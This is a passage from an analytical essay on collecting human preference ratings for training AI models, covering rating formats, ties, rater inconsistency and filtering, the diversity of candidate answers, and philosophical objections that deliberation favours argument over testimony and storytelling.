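A developer that asks raters whether answers are offensive, and trains its model to avoid everything they flag, may therefore get a model stricter than the raters would want. The risk is probably smaller for text than the results for meals suggest, since only 3.5% of the forum comments got significantly different verdicts. Detailed guidelines might not remove the risk. Balagopalan and colleagues point out that even the people with full guidelines in Röttger's experiment were classifying posts, and never had to decide whether someone had broken a content policy. Neither experiment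 tested giving raters authority over the rules, because nobody had to say what the rule should be.

### Guessing what other people think

A developer that wants evidence about a community's views can ask members for their own opinions or ask raters to estimate what the community thinks. Coyne's example question about what "most people" would find offensive illustrates the second approach.

*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately people estimate what others find toxic. At least 50 Americans from a particular gender group judged each of 120 online comments. Other people, who never saw those judgements, estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find each comment toxic. Their estimates were systematically too low, and their errors were larger for groups they didn't belong to, especially when women estimated men's views. A developer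 that asks raters what most people would find offensive may therefore end up with a dataset that understates offence.

Language models did better than individual people at the same task. For women's views, one model's estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own judgements. This makes AI a serious alternative to people as a source of evidence about a large group's average opinion. Amin and colleagues still see a need for people when the group is small or very specific, or when taking part matters in itself. Even an accurate estimate can't replace authority, which depends on who is deciding.

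Researchers can also ask the same person how they react to a post and how they think others would react. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), people also predicted the reactions of those with other political loyalties, and it was hard to train a machine-learning model to reproduce these predictions.

### What raters still decide for themselves

Instructions rarely settle every case, since good principles can conflict. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare the freedom this leaves to raters with the discretion of judges, and try to measure it. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, decide which answer in each pair better satisfied each of 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and respecting human rights. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, GPT-4o either chose the same answer for every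 principle that distinguished the two or found that none did.

Even where the principles favored the same answer, raters chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, they did so 14.4% of the time for overall preference and 20.0% when judging helpfulness alone.

Buyl and colleagues' evidence is too weak to support their claim that these choices are arbitrary or their comparison of current practice to a kangaroo court. They chose the 21 principles themselves after the ratings were made, and Anthropic had let its raters decide what "harmful" meant. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. When it acted as a rater, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but that consensus consisted of its own opinions. Some of the 28.9% is probably due to carelessness, and some may reflect reasons that the 21 principles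 leave out.

When principles conflicted, Anthropic's raters tended to side with rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and they gave the lowest priority to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. No principle won every time. Reward models trained on these choices learned a similar order of priorities, reversing the raters' order for only 14–21% of pairs of principles. For language models fine-tuned with those reward models, the figure was 44–71%, no better than before the fine-tuning. This may reflect a flaw in the measurement rather than a serious loss between the reward model and the finished model. The researchers asked each model which answer it preferred, and one model went against the consensus about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than chance.

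Replacing raters with an AI shifts this discretion but does not remove it. According to Buyl and colleagues, the model in Anthropic's constitutional method consults one principle at a time, which leaves open how it should settle conflicts between principles. Coyne regards the choice of principles as extension, because the designers make it, and the application of those principles as a kind of evidence that the model draws from its training text.

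All three roles are based on the assumption that raters have a judgement to give, but Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that they always do. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when an interviewer repeated a political question months later. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever catches their attention. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two datasets of human feedback. Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The verdicts therefore depend on which raters are kept, but this doesn't show that the remaining majority is closer to what people value.

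How a developer should handle inconsistent raters depends on their role. Under extension, the developer can write clearer guidelines or find other raters. Under authority, removing everyone who wavers would leave a panel that no longer represented the public, so the developer would do better to give those people more time and information. Consistency checks also miss some problems. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "comforting", both will pass. The developer would have to look for patterns across groups of raters, or ask them what they thought the word meant, to discover that they were answering different questions.

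## What the rating form can record

The rater in the epilepsy example who once told an employer and lost the job, whom I'll call Ruth, thinks answer A is much safer advice than answer B. A advises waiting, and B favours mentioning the epilepsy at the interview. But A is curt, while B is kind and explains what colleagues should do during a seizure. Overall, Ruth narrowly prefers A.

How much of this reaches the dataset depends on the rating format:

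| Rating format | What Ruth can enter | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two answers | A | That B is better in some ways, and that it was close |
| Choice with a tie option | A or "tie" | If she enters "tie", that she has strong views about both answers |
| Ranking of four answers | C, A, B, D | How far apart neighbouring answers are |
| Score from 1 to 7 | A 5, B 5 | A's narrow lead, and what earned each answer its points |
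| Separate scores from 1 to 7 | Advice: A 6, B 2. Warmth: A 3, B 6. Detail: A 3, B 5 | How much each quality matters to her |

None of these entries mentions the lost job, though a written comment could.

### Choices and ties

In a forced choice, Ruth's vote for A looks the same as a vote from someone who sees no merit in B. With many raters per pair, the split between A and B would show that people disagree, but most pairs in a typical dataset have only one rater. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model trained on such choices could predict the split. Three people estimated, for 150 pairs, how many users out of ten would prefer each answer. The model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the question had a single correct answer, but only at 0.57 when several answers could be correct. The test was small, and people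 are often poor judges of what others think, as Amin and colleagues found with toxic comments.

A rater with no preference still has to pick something. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that such raters pick at random, and argues that the reward model then misjudges how strong people's preferences are. Suppose that 40 of 100 raters prefer A, 10 prefer B and 50 have no preference. The same opinions can produce three different gaps between the answers' scores:

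- Without a tie option, the undecided raters split evenly, A wins by 65 to 35, and the best-fitting gap is 0.62.
- With a tie option, if the developer throws the ties away, A wins by 40 to 10 and the gap is 1.39.
- If the developer keeps the ties and uses the Rao-Kupper model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula with a number for how readily people declare a tie, the gap is about 0.90.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry formula does not allow for ties, a weakness that *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) tries to fix. Because of this weakness, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, dropped every "equal" judgment before training on direct choices. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) warns that dropping ties leaves less data and a worse reward model.

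A tie can also mean several things. Ruth might click "tie" because each answer is better in some way. Other raters might click it because both answers are fine, because both are useless, or because they know nothing about epilepsy. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of votes from Arena and found that 30–40% were ties. The usual ranking systems treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally good. When Tang and colleagues updated the rankings without using ties, their predictions of later votes improved by 1–3%. Ties were over a third more likely on questions that an AI judge had marked as very easy or completely objective, while how close the two models were in the rankings made almost no difference. Many ties on Arena therefore seem to depend more on the question than on the models. Separate buttons for "both good", "both bad" and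 "I can't judge" would make a tie easier to interpret.

### Rankings and the size of a difference

Suppose the form also shows answer C, a fuller version of A, and answer D, which is about diabetes. Ruth's ranking of C, A, B, D gives the developer more information than a single choice would, but it also requires her to put the answers in a consistent order. In separate comparisons, she might prefer A to B for its safety, B to another answer for its kindness, and that other answer to A for its detail. These preferences form a circle, which a ranking can't record, so she would have to reverse at least one of them.

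Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, had 360 people use one of six forms to steer a program that summarised news articles or adjusted the colours of photographs. People took longer over a screen with several options than over a pair, but no longer per option. Ou and colleagues recommend a ranking form with slots running from "terrible" to "excellent", where people can put two options in the same slot and mark any option "I don't know". Each participant was adjusting results to their own taste, so the study doesn't show which format makes the best training data for a model that serves everyone.

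Those slots address the main weakness of an ordinary ranking, which is that it doesn't show how much better one answer is than another. C beats A by one place and B beats D by one place, although only D is useless. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows why this matters when a developer has to choose between models. If one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another polishes the wording of two harmless answers, the second leads two to one when only wins are counted. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only data on which answer is better can always find the model the developer would most want.

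One proposal is to ask raters how much they would pay to have the better answer instead of the worse one. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, and said it took about 6–10% longer than only choosing the better answer. In one pair, the worse answer was a spreadsheet error message, and the better one was worth 6.34 more. In another, both answers explained "nuclear family" correctly, and the better one was worth 0.13 more. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone.

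Raters did not pay the amounts they gave, and the same sum matters more to some people than to others. Whitfill and Slocum therefore rescale each rater's amounts by that rater's typical spread. This stops wealthy raters from counting for more, but it also removes any sign that one person has more at stake than another across the whole set of questions.

### Scores on a scale

A score can show that both answers are good or both are bad, which a choice or a ranking can't. But a seven-point scale can be too coarse to show Ruth's narrow preference, which a finer scale could record. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) describes a slider from 1 ("Terrible") to 100 ("Perfect"). The slider hides the number so that people don't anchor on it, an idea borrowed from PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations with ratings from 1,500 people. Researchers have also fine-tuned models on five-point and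 binary ratings to see whether the extra detail helps.

People may also judge an answer differently when they score it by itself. Ruth might give B a 6 on its own because she notices its kindness, and A a 4 on its own because its tone puts her off. When she sees them side by side, the difference in advice stands out and she picks A. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people can choose one option and give the other a higher number.

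Bansal and colleagues collected both scores from 1 to 7 and direct choices for the same 500 pairs of model answers. The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6% of the pairs. Chance alone would have produced about 33% agreement, given how often each method produced a tie or a win for either answer. Most of the mismatches were mild, with one method giving a tie and the other a winner (about 45% of all pairs). The methods picked opposite winners for 14.2%. Some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement, since people using the same form also often differed.

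The format also affected the evaluation of trained systems. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on AI-generated scores and another on AI-generated choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results with a rival model's answers, the choice-trained system gained 11.2 percentage points over the starting model and the score-trained system gained 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the choice-trained system gained 4.3 points and the score-trained system gained 5.0. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate how much improvement users will notice.

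### Separate scores for separate qualities

Only the last row of the table shows that Ruth's view is mixed. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend this format for answers with both strengths and weaknesses, because a rater who is asked for a single verdict may base it on whichever quality they happen to notice.

The weight given to each quality can decide the result. A plain average of Ruth's scores gives A 4.0 and B 4.3, so the most detailed form in the table would record the opposite of her preference. If advice counted for half the total, A would win 4.5 to 3.75. A developer can avoid guessing the weights by also asking for an overall choice and estimating from many ratings how much each quality matters to people.

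*JudgeProfile* (2026) reports a small test in which seven people gave an overall preference on 23 pairs of answers and then judged two or three specific attributes of each pair. Agreement on the overall preference ranged from 40% to 100% across pairs, and agreement on attributes from 58% to 100%. This fits the idea that people can see the same strengths and weaknesses and still weigh them differently. But the researchers picked nearly all the pairs because AI judges disagreed about them, so the test can't show how common this is.

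The developer also chooses which qualities to list. "Advice" is a broad heading, so Ruth's low score for B under it could mean that B gets the law wrong, that it is badly explained, or that someone who follows it could lose their job.

### Answers that nobody offered

Whatever the format, Ruth can only judge the answers on the screen. She might prefer an answer that advises signing the contract and then telling one trusted manager in writing, but her ratings can't favour that answer if the model never writes it.

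Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied this problem on a large scale. In one of their examples, a user writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people want a reply that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, but raters can't reveal that difference if every candidate reply is secular.

The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, two of the answers expressed opposite ends of a value dimension, one was balanced and one was a Llama model's default answer. The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from "survival" values,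 meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. The researchers averaged each person's choices to place them on both dimensions. They placed 21 language models on the same dimensions by having an AI judge classify the models' own answers.

In every country, people's positions spread widely around the middle. In English, the models' answers fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner, which contained only 41% of people's positions. Some of the human spread is probably noise, because each person's position rests on at most about seven choices per dimension, and people choosing at random would also scatter around the middle. Noise doesn't explain why all 21 models ended up in the same corner.

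Developers usually produce candidates by having a model answer the same prompt several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Only 15% of sets of four answers made this way included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival-oriented one. More randomness didn't reliably raise these shares. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write all four answers at once and told it that the answers should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The shares rose to 60% and 53%, even though the instruction named no specific values.

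They then used the PRISM prompts to test whether models could learn more from these sets. An AI judge picked the answer in each pair that better fitted a given value, as a rater with firm views might, and the team trained Llama models on its choices. Models trained on ordinary candidates, even ones from 21 models, expressed the chosen value little more than the original models did, winning about half of their comparisons with them. Models trained on the deliberately varied candidates won around 70–90%.

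The same AI judge made the training choices and scored the results, with no human raters. The experiment shows that offering a narrow range of answers can keep a model from learning a preference, but not that people would be happier with the trained model. Recruiting a more diverse pool of raters may therefore achieve little if they all choose between near-identical answers.

Zhang and colleagues used their method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. For the opening message of each conversation, raters saw three deliberately varied answers and one default.

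Even this menu contains only the answers a model produces when asked for diverse values. It is more likely to include a religious answer to grief than Ruth's advice about the trusted manager, which isn't at either end of a value dimension. Ruth could add that advice herself if the form let her write or edit an answer, though that would take longer.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

Ruth at least has an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues, who doubt that every rater does, sort ratings into four types:

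- **Non-attitudes.** The rater has no view and answers because the form requires it. One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
- **Constructed preferences.** The rater forms a view on the spot. One person gave a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps finding it balanced the first time and evasive the second.
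- **Measurement artifacts.** The rating reflects confusion or inattention. Someone gave 91 to a reply that merely repeated the user's message.
- **Genuine preferences.** The rater has a real view, though it may not be fully settled.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of consistency to tell these apart. A developer can show a rater the same item again later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the answers, or compare the rater's judgements on different items that involve the same value. They applied the first two tests to existing data from PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). In *PluriHarms*, 100 raters each scored the harmfulness of 150 requests from 0 to 100.

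A rater's scores for two similar items counted as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. That is about one standard deviation of such differences, so smaller gaps count as ordinary variation. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

Both figures include some reasonable differences. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical answers, and people may well score two different answers differently. The similar requests in PluriHarms weren't always equivalent either. The best evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases with the same message, answer and model. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as genuine but unsettled. They judged whether anyone could plausibly have a view on the content, without asking the raters. PRISM's raters also saw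 each answer alongside others, so a greeting may have scored low because the others were better.

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. A rater's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person scored two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. Most people were fairly steady, but a sizeable minority reacted strongly to wording.

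### What a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of harm verdicts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points, but the details in their appendix support smaller effects.

They split the PluriHarms raters at the median, so the filter removes half of them. The steadier half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the other half's, so dropping the less steady half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points. To test verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the steadier half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts, and drawing only from the less steady half flipped 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, but the filter itself changed only the 17, or about 11%. A random half would probably have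 flipped a few close verdicts too, but they didn't test one.

This result does not use the 15-point threshold. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues measured the variance (spread) of the rater's scores. They divided it by the variance they would expect from an equally large random selection of that person's scores. A ratio near 0 means the rater scores everything within a theme alike, and a ratio near 1 means the theme makes no difference to the spread.

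A high ratio can come from careful reading as well as careless clicking. Imagine five requests about self-harm, ranging from a parent's question about warning signs to a request for methods. One rater considers who is asking and why, and gives scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Another reacts mainly to the topic and gives 80, 85, 90, 90 and 95. The variances are 800 and 26. If a random selection of either rater's scores would have a variance of 900, their ratios are 0.89 and 0.03, and the filter is far more likely to remove the first rater.

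This problem is especially serious for PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues built it from requests that range from benign to clearly harmful, with most near the middle. They found that features of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in scores, compared with about 2% for the raters' backgrounds and psychology, so raters were evidently responding to what the requests contained. The problem may also help explain why the "consistent" raters were stricter, because someone who judges by topic will give a high score to a mild request on an alarming subject.

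Tests that compare similar requests can also misclassify an unusual reading as the lack of a view. In one PluriHarms pair, both requests ask which household items people use to injure themselves, and one adds that the user wants to avoid the risks. Ghafouri and colleagues expected raters to find that version less harmful. One person scored it 45 points higher, which the researchers classed as a probable non-attitude. But someone who has lived with self-harm might read "to avoid them" as a sign that the user is in danger, and think a list of items riskier for that user than for a curious stranger. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that such ratings could reflect values they don't understand.

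The filter probably wouldn't remove one demographic group much more than another, because age, education, race, politics and the other traits checked predicted almost none of the differences in inconsistency. It would remove lenient raters more often, and perhaps people who judge case by case, whatever their background. Whether the remaining ratings would train a better reward model is still untested.

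Showing raters exactly the same item twice is a safer check, because careful reading is less likely to explain a large difference between their two scores. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They also advise developers to review flagged raters before excluding anyone. If that review includes a conversation, the person who scored the self-harm request higher could explain why.

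## The objection that argument is favoured over testimony and storytelling

A rater who has to explain a surprising score might give an argument or describe something that happened to them. Since the 1990s, several political philosophers have objected that public discussion gives too much weight to people who argue and too little to people who speak from experience, and that this helps those who already have power. They were thinking of public meetings and juries. Preference rating differs from a meeting in ways that weaken the objection at some steps and strengthen it at others.

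### Being present and being heard

The objection grew out of a debate about deliberative democracy, the view that citizens should justify their positions to one another as well as vote. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whose work inspired much of this view, held that the better argument should prevail, whoever makes it.

The American philosopher Iris Marion Young supported discussion as an ideal but thought it could silence people. *Public Reason that Speaks to People* (Chambers, 2007) explains that her book *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) distinguishes two kinds of exclusion. External exclusion keeps people out of a discussion. Internal exclusion happens when people are in the room but others take them less seriously because of how they speak. Suppose a city holds a hearing about bus routes on a weekday afternoon. A cleaner who can't leave work suffers external exclusion. If she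 comes and describes waiting an hour in the rain with a sick child, and the chair then asks whether anyone has a "substantive" point, she suffers internal exclusion.

Young had already criticised the norms behind this in her 1996 essay *Communication and the Other*. She wrote that people who hold them "tend falsely to identify objectivity with calm and absence of emotional expression" (quoted in The Evergreen State College's *Deliberation as dispassionate and disembodied*). A tenant angry about an eviction can therefore seem less objective than the landlord's lawyer, although both have a stake in the outcome.

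Chambers finds three arguments in Young's defence of rhetoric, meaning speech that uses emotion and imagery and appeals to a particular audience. The first is that speakers often adopt a dispassionate tone to make self-interested claims look neutral. The second is that attempts to single out a neutral way of speaking tend to exclude people with less power. The third is that rhetoric can improve a discussion, because a speaker who wants to move an audience has to pay attention to what that audience needs. Chambers thinks the third has had the most influence, since it gives even people who care little about fairness a reason to listen to more than arguments.

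Young did not want to abolish argument. She proposed greeting, rhetoric and storytelling "in addition to critical argument", as The Evergreen State College's *Elements of communicative democracy* quotes her. Greeting means openly acknowledging the people one hopes to persuade. Storytelling, in her account, can convey three things:

- What life is like in a particular social position. Young imagines wheelchair users who want their university to remove obstacles, and who make their case by describing what a day on campus involves.
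- Where a group's values come from. The Lakota, she writes, explain what the Black Hills mean to them through stories, because no set of premises would lead an outsider to the same attachment.
- How the whole of society looks from that position, including how other people's decisions affect those who hold it.

Lynn Sanders, a political scientist, went further in *Against Deliberation* (1997). Passages that the political theorist Peter Levine reproduces contain two complaints. The first is that some citizens are better than others at putting their views in "rational, reasonable terms", so they seem to be good deliberators before anyone has examined what they say. Better education could in principle fix that. The second is harder to answer: "Some people might be ignored no matter how good their reasons are." Argument can't refute a prejudice that nobody states, so teaching the cleaner to argue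 like a lawyer might not help her.

Sanders proposed testimony as an alternative model, in which people would state their own perspective in their own words without first having to show that it served a common interest. Testimony overlaps with storytelling but isn't the same. Ruth, the imagined rater with epilepsy, gives testimony if she says, "I lost a job because I told an employer about my epilepsy," and tells a story if she describes the friendly interview, the week of silence and the phone call.

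Young and Sanders both rely on the factual claim that a demand for argument puts people with less power at a disadvantage. Levine writes that he and Rose Marie Nierras found many activists from the Global South who felt these worries acutely. This is evidence that people experience the problem, but it can't show how often groups ignore good reasons because of how they are expressed.

### Prejudice about the speaker

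Miranda Fricker's term "testimonial injustice", from *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), describes something close to Sanders's second complaint. It occurs when prejudice about who a speaker is causes a hearer to give them less credibility than they are due. One of Fricker's examples comes from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects Tom Ripley of having something to do with the disappearance of her fiancé, Dickie Greenleaf. Dickie's father answers, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts," and Ripley goes free.

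Greenleaf doubts Marge because she is a woman, and he also dismisses the kind of reason she gives. Either fault can occur without the other. A hospital board that believes a surgeon's anecdote but doubts a cleaner's statistics is prejudiced about people, but it doesn't prefer argument to stories. A board that ignores all anecdotes, including the surgeon's, prefers one kind of reason without being prejudiced about people.

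Fricker's central cases of testimonial injustice involve prejudice about identity that follows a person through work, education and the rest of life. She also allows for incidental cases. If a science journal's referees have a dogmatic prejudice against a research method, researchers who use it suffer this injustice, although it may not affect them anywhere else. By analogy, dismissing every story out of habit might be an incidental injustice, though doubting a particular story on good grounds would not be.

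*Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) gives a recent case from Flint, Michigan. After the city switched its water supply to the Flint River, residents reported discoloured water that smelled of sewage, and officials repeatedly dismissed them. The contamination became a national story only after academics measured high levels of lead. The residents' testimony was good evidence from the beginning, and officials who treated it that way could have tested the water much sooner. Kay and colleagues also acknowledge the criticism that Fricker gave too little credit to Black feminist scholars who explored similar ideas before her. Patricia Hill Collins, for example, had written about the knowledge that Black women gain from lived experience.

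Fricker's other main concept, hermeneutical injustice, concerns people who struggle to make an experience understood because society has no adequate concept for it. Carmita Wood left a university job in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. When she applied for unemployment benefits, she couldn't give the official a reason he would recognise. The term "sexual harassment" didn't exist until women planning a public meeting about such behaviour invented it, after telling one another what had happened to them. Their stories led to the concept that later legal arguments depended on.

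### What stories can get wrong

A true story can mislead people about how common something is. Suppose 1,000 applicants tell an employer about an illness and 30 of them lose the job offer. If half of those 30 tell others about it, but only one in 20 of the rest do, there will be 15 stories of losing the offer and about 48 of keeping it. Nearly a quarter of the stories will describe a loss that happened to 3% of applicants. Someone who hears only the most dramatic story will misjudge the risk even more.

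Stories are also awkward to challenge. If Ruth says she lost a job because of her disclosure, a listener who disagrees with her advice may seem to be calling her a liar. Separating the event from the conclusions drawn from it helps, because a listener can accept that Ruth lost the job and still ask whether the employer had another reason, or whether the law has changed.

The political theorist John Dryzek, in *Deliberative Democracy and Beyond* (2000), would admit stories and rhetoric only if they coerce no one and connect the particular to the general. Ruth's story meets the second condition if it points to something that affects other applicants, such as an employer's freedom to drop a candidate without explanation, but not if it shows only that one manager was unpleasant. Dryzek applies the ban on coercion to arguments as well, and notes that a group can coerce storytellers by making it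 plain which stories it wants to hear.

This test is sensible but demanding. Carmita Wood could not have passed it alone, because she lacked the general term that would have connected her case to others. A forum that applied Dryzek's test to each speaker separately would reject the stories that matter most for finding new problems. It would do better to collect the stories first and then look for what they have in common. *Storytelling in deliberation* describes a proposal of this kind by Bächtiger and colleagues, in which people tell stories early and turn to formal argument later. The philosopher Wu (2022), in *論審議的多元溝通模式* ("On plural modes of communication in deliberation"), likewise argues that stories and rhetoric can be useful at several stages if they meet minimum standards.

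Another reply, from Levine, is that powerful people often refuse to give reasons at all. Autocrats say "because I said so," and ordinary people have long demanded reasons from rulers who would rather not give them. A rule that everyone must give reasons can therefore protect the weak. Levine still takes Sanders's concerns seriously, and thinks they apply best to settings such as American juries, where advantaged people tend to prevail in the discussion. Whether a demand for reasons helps or hurts seems to depend on who has to give them. Requiring AI companies to justify their decisions to raters would work quite differently from requiring raters to justify their choices to companies.

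In *Narrative Deliberation*, Engelken-Jorge (2016) questions the contrast between argument and storytelling. He claims that some arguments can't be formulated without a story, and gives the theory of deliberative democracy as an example because it rests on a narrative. If he is right, anyone sorting comments into "argument" and "story" will often have to put the same comment in both categories.

### Stories in a forum about Ground Zero

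In *Is Telling Stories Good for Democracy?* (2006), the sociologists Francesca Polletta and John Lee studied online discussion groups from Listening to the City, a 2002 public forum on rebuilding Lower Manhattan after the September 11 attacks. They separated claims that came with a story from those that came with other kinds of reasons, and examined how the rest of the group responded.

People who told stories got a sympathetic hearing for opinions that probably wouldn't have had one otherwise. Polletta and Lee think the ambiguity of stories helped. A story doesn't have to state its conclusion, so people could use one to disagree, or to hint at a compromise, without attacking anybody. But people were reluctant to tell stories in discussions they saw as technical or about policy. They seemed to share a belief that stories suit only some topics.

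Much of the disadvantage to storytelling in these groups arose when people decided that a story would be out of place, before listeners could respond to one. Listeners did not simply dismiss the stories they heard, though a reader of Young or Sanders might expect them to. The participants had volunteered for an online forum and were discussing an event that many of them had lived through, so they may have been unusually patient with each other's stories.

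Stories weren't always conciliatory, either. Laura Black's *Listening to the City* (2009), a close reading of discussions from the same forum, found four types of story. Some introduced the teller, some described a change in the teller's outlook, and others served as arguments, either on behalf of the whole group or against another member. This gives some support to Engelken-Jorge's doubts about a sharp line between storytelling and argument.

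### Why a bare choice doesn't favour argument

Deliberative democrats began by objecting that voting records people's preferences but not their reasons, and they proposed discussion as an improvement. Young and Sanders then objected that this discussion favours argument over testimony and storytelling. Most of their objection doesn't apply to preference rating, because choosing between two answers is much more like voting than like discussion.

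Ruth and an employment lawyer can both click on answer A without explaining why, and their clicks count equally. Ruth doesn't need to write well, stay calm or persuade a sceptical chair. Like a secret ballot, this lets her have a say without telling strangers about her epilepsy, which may matter a good deal to someone who has already suffered for telling people.

This equality comes from discarding every reason, the lawyer's argument as well as Ruth's story, and no rater can persuade another. Suppose ten people judge the two answers. Ruth and the lawyer choose A, and the other eight choose B because it is kinder. The reward model's best-fitting scores put B ahead by ln(8/2), or about 1.39. If the ten had talked first and Ruth's story had persuaded four of the others, A would have won by six to four and led by about 0.41. The lawyer's argument might have done the same. Without that conversation,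 what Ruth and the lawyer know affects the model only through their two votes out of ten.

Being unable to explain a preference therefore affects some raters more than others, even though the restriction is the same for all. Raters who prefer a kind answer lose nothing, because everyone already understands why kindness is good, but people with uncommon knowledge lose the chance to spread it. Some of that knowledge, like the lawyer's, is available for other raters to look up, but some, like Ruth's, might not be written down anywhere.

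Isolating raters also has benefits. If Ruth's experience was rare, a discussion might have led four people to the wrong answer, and a vivid story can mislead people more easily than a dull statistic. Condorcet's jury theorem also assumes that people judge independently. A developer who lets raters talk gives up some of that independence for the chance that they will learn from each other.

Fricker's concept of testimonial injustice fits Ruth's case poorly. Nobody disbelieves her, because the form doesn't let her give her reason. Fricker also recognises a pre-emptive kind of injustice, in which prejudice keeps people from being asked for what they know, but a developer who leaves out the comment box for everyone to save time is not acting on a prejudice about Ruth. Young's idea of internal exclusion fits somewhat better, since Ruth takes part but her reason has no effect as a reason. However,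 internal exclusion involves treating some ways of speaking as worth less than others, and the form gives no weight to the lawyer's way of speaking either.

### Four places where a bias could enter

A preference for argument could also affect who passes screening, how raters understand their instructions, which written reasons a developer accepts, and what kind of answer the model learns to give.

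This list is an inference from how developers collect ratings. The works by Young, Sanders and Fricker don't discuss AI training. Kay and colleagues apply Fricker's ideas to AI, but mainly to what models produce and how people use it. Coyne comes closer, arguing that a company may wrong people as knowers if it excludes them from judging facts, but that argument is about who takes part, not whether they argue or tell stories. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) discusses the preference for formal reasoning over stories in public deliberation that uses language models.

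Screening could plausibly introduce this bias, because OpenAI and Anthropic both selected early raters partly for their writing. Sanders warned about citizens who "appear already to be deliberating", and a candidate with polished prose may similarly appear to have good judgement. If Ruth writes awkwardly, she could lose her say on every question, including those she could have answered with a click. But writing well isn't the same as arguing well, and a gifted storyteller might impress the selectors more than a lawyer would. Neither company reported rejecting anyone for relying on experience.

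Instructions can discourage raters from using what they know. OpenAI told its raters to skip tasks for which they lacked expertise. Ruth might take "expertise" to mean a professional qualification and skip the question about epilepsy. That would leave it to someone who knows less and doesn't notice that the question calls for any expertise. This is more believable because Polletta and Lee found that people in their groups also held back when a topic seemed technical. A developer that treats ratings as evidence, in Coyne's sense, could tell raters that living with an illness counts as knowing about it.

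### When raters have to write down their reasons

The original objection applies most directly when the form requires an explanation. Somebody, or some model, then reads the words and decides whether they are good enough. Three raters might defend answer A like this:

- "An employer who learns of a health condition before making an offer can reject the applicant without giving a reason. Waiting removes that opportunity."
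- "I told them at the interview. They had been so friendly, and then I never heard back."
- "A is shorter and clearer."

A reviewer who required every reason to refer to the answer's text would accept the comment about length and might reject Ruth's, the second. A reviewer who wanted a general principle would prefer the first, about employers in general. But only Ruth's comment reports something that happened. The rater who wrote about employers may be right, but gives no sign of having seen it happen.

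A developer could have a language model rewrite Ruth's comment as an argument. Sharoff suggests something similar for public consultations, where models could turn personal stories into structured contributions that officials find easier to use. Ruth's comment might become "Disclosure at interview may lead to rejection." This version would pass Dryzek's test because it is a general claim, but a reader could no longer tell that it rests on one person's experience, or ask Ruth what the employer knew and when. The developer could easily keep both versions.

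Rewriting also leaves the preference for argument in place and helps people comply with it. That may be the best option for someone who has to deal with an institution soon. But it falls far short of what Young called for in a line that Chambers quotes, where participants "listen to all modes of expression" that aim at solving a shared problem.

### When raters reward answers that argue

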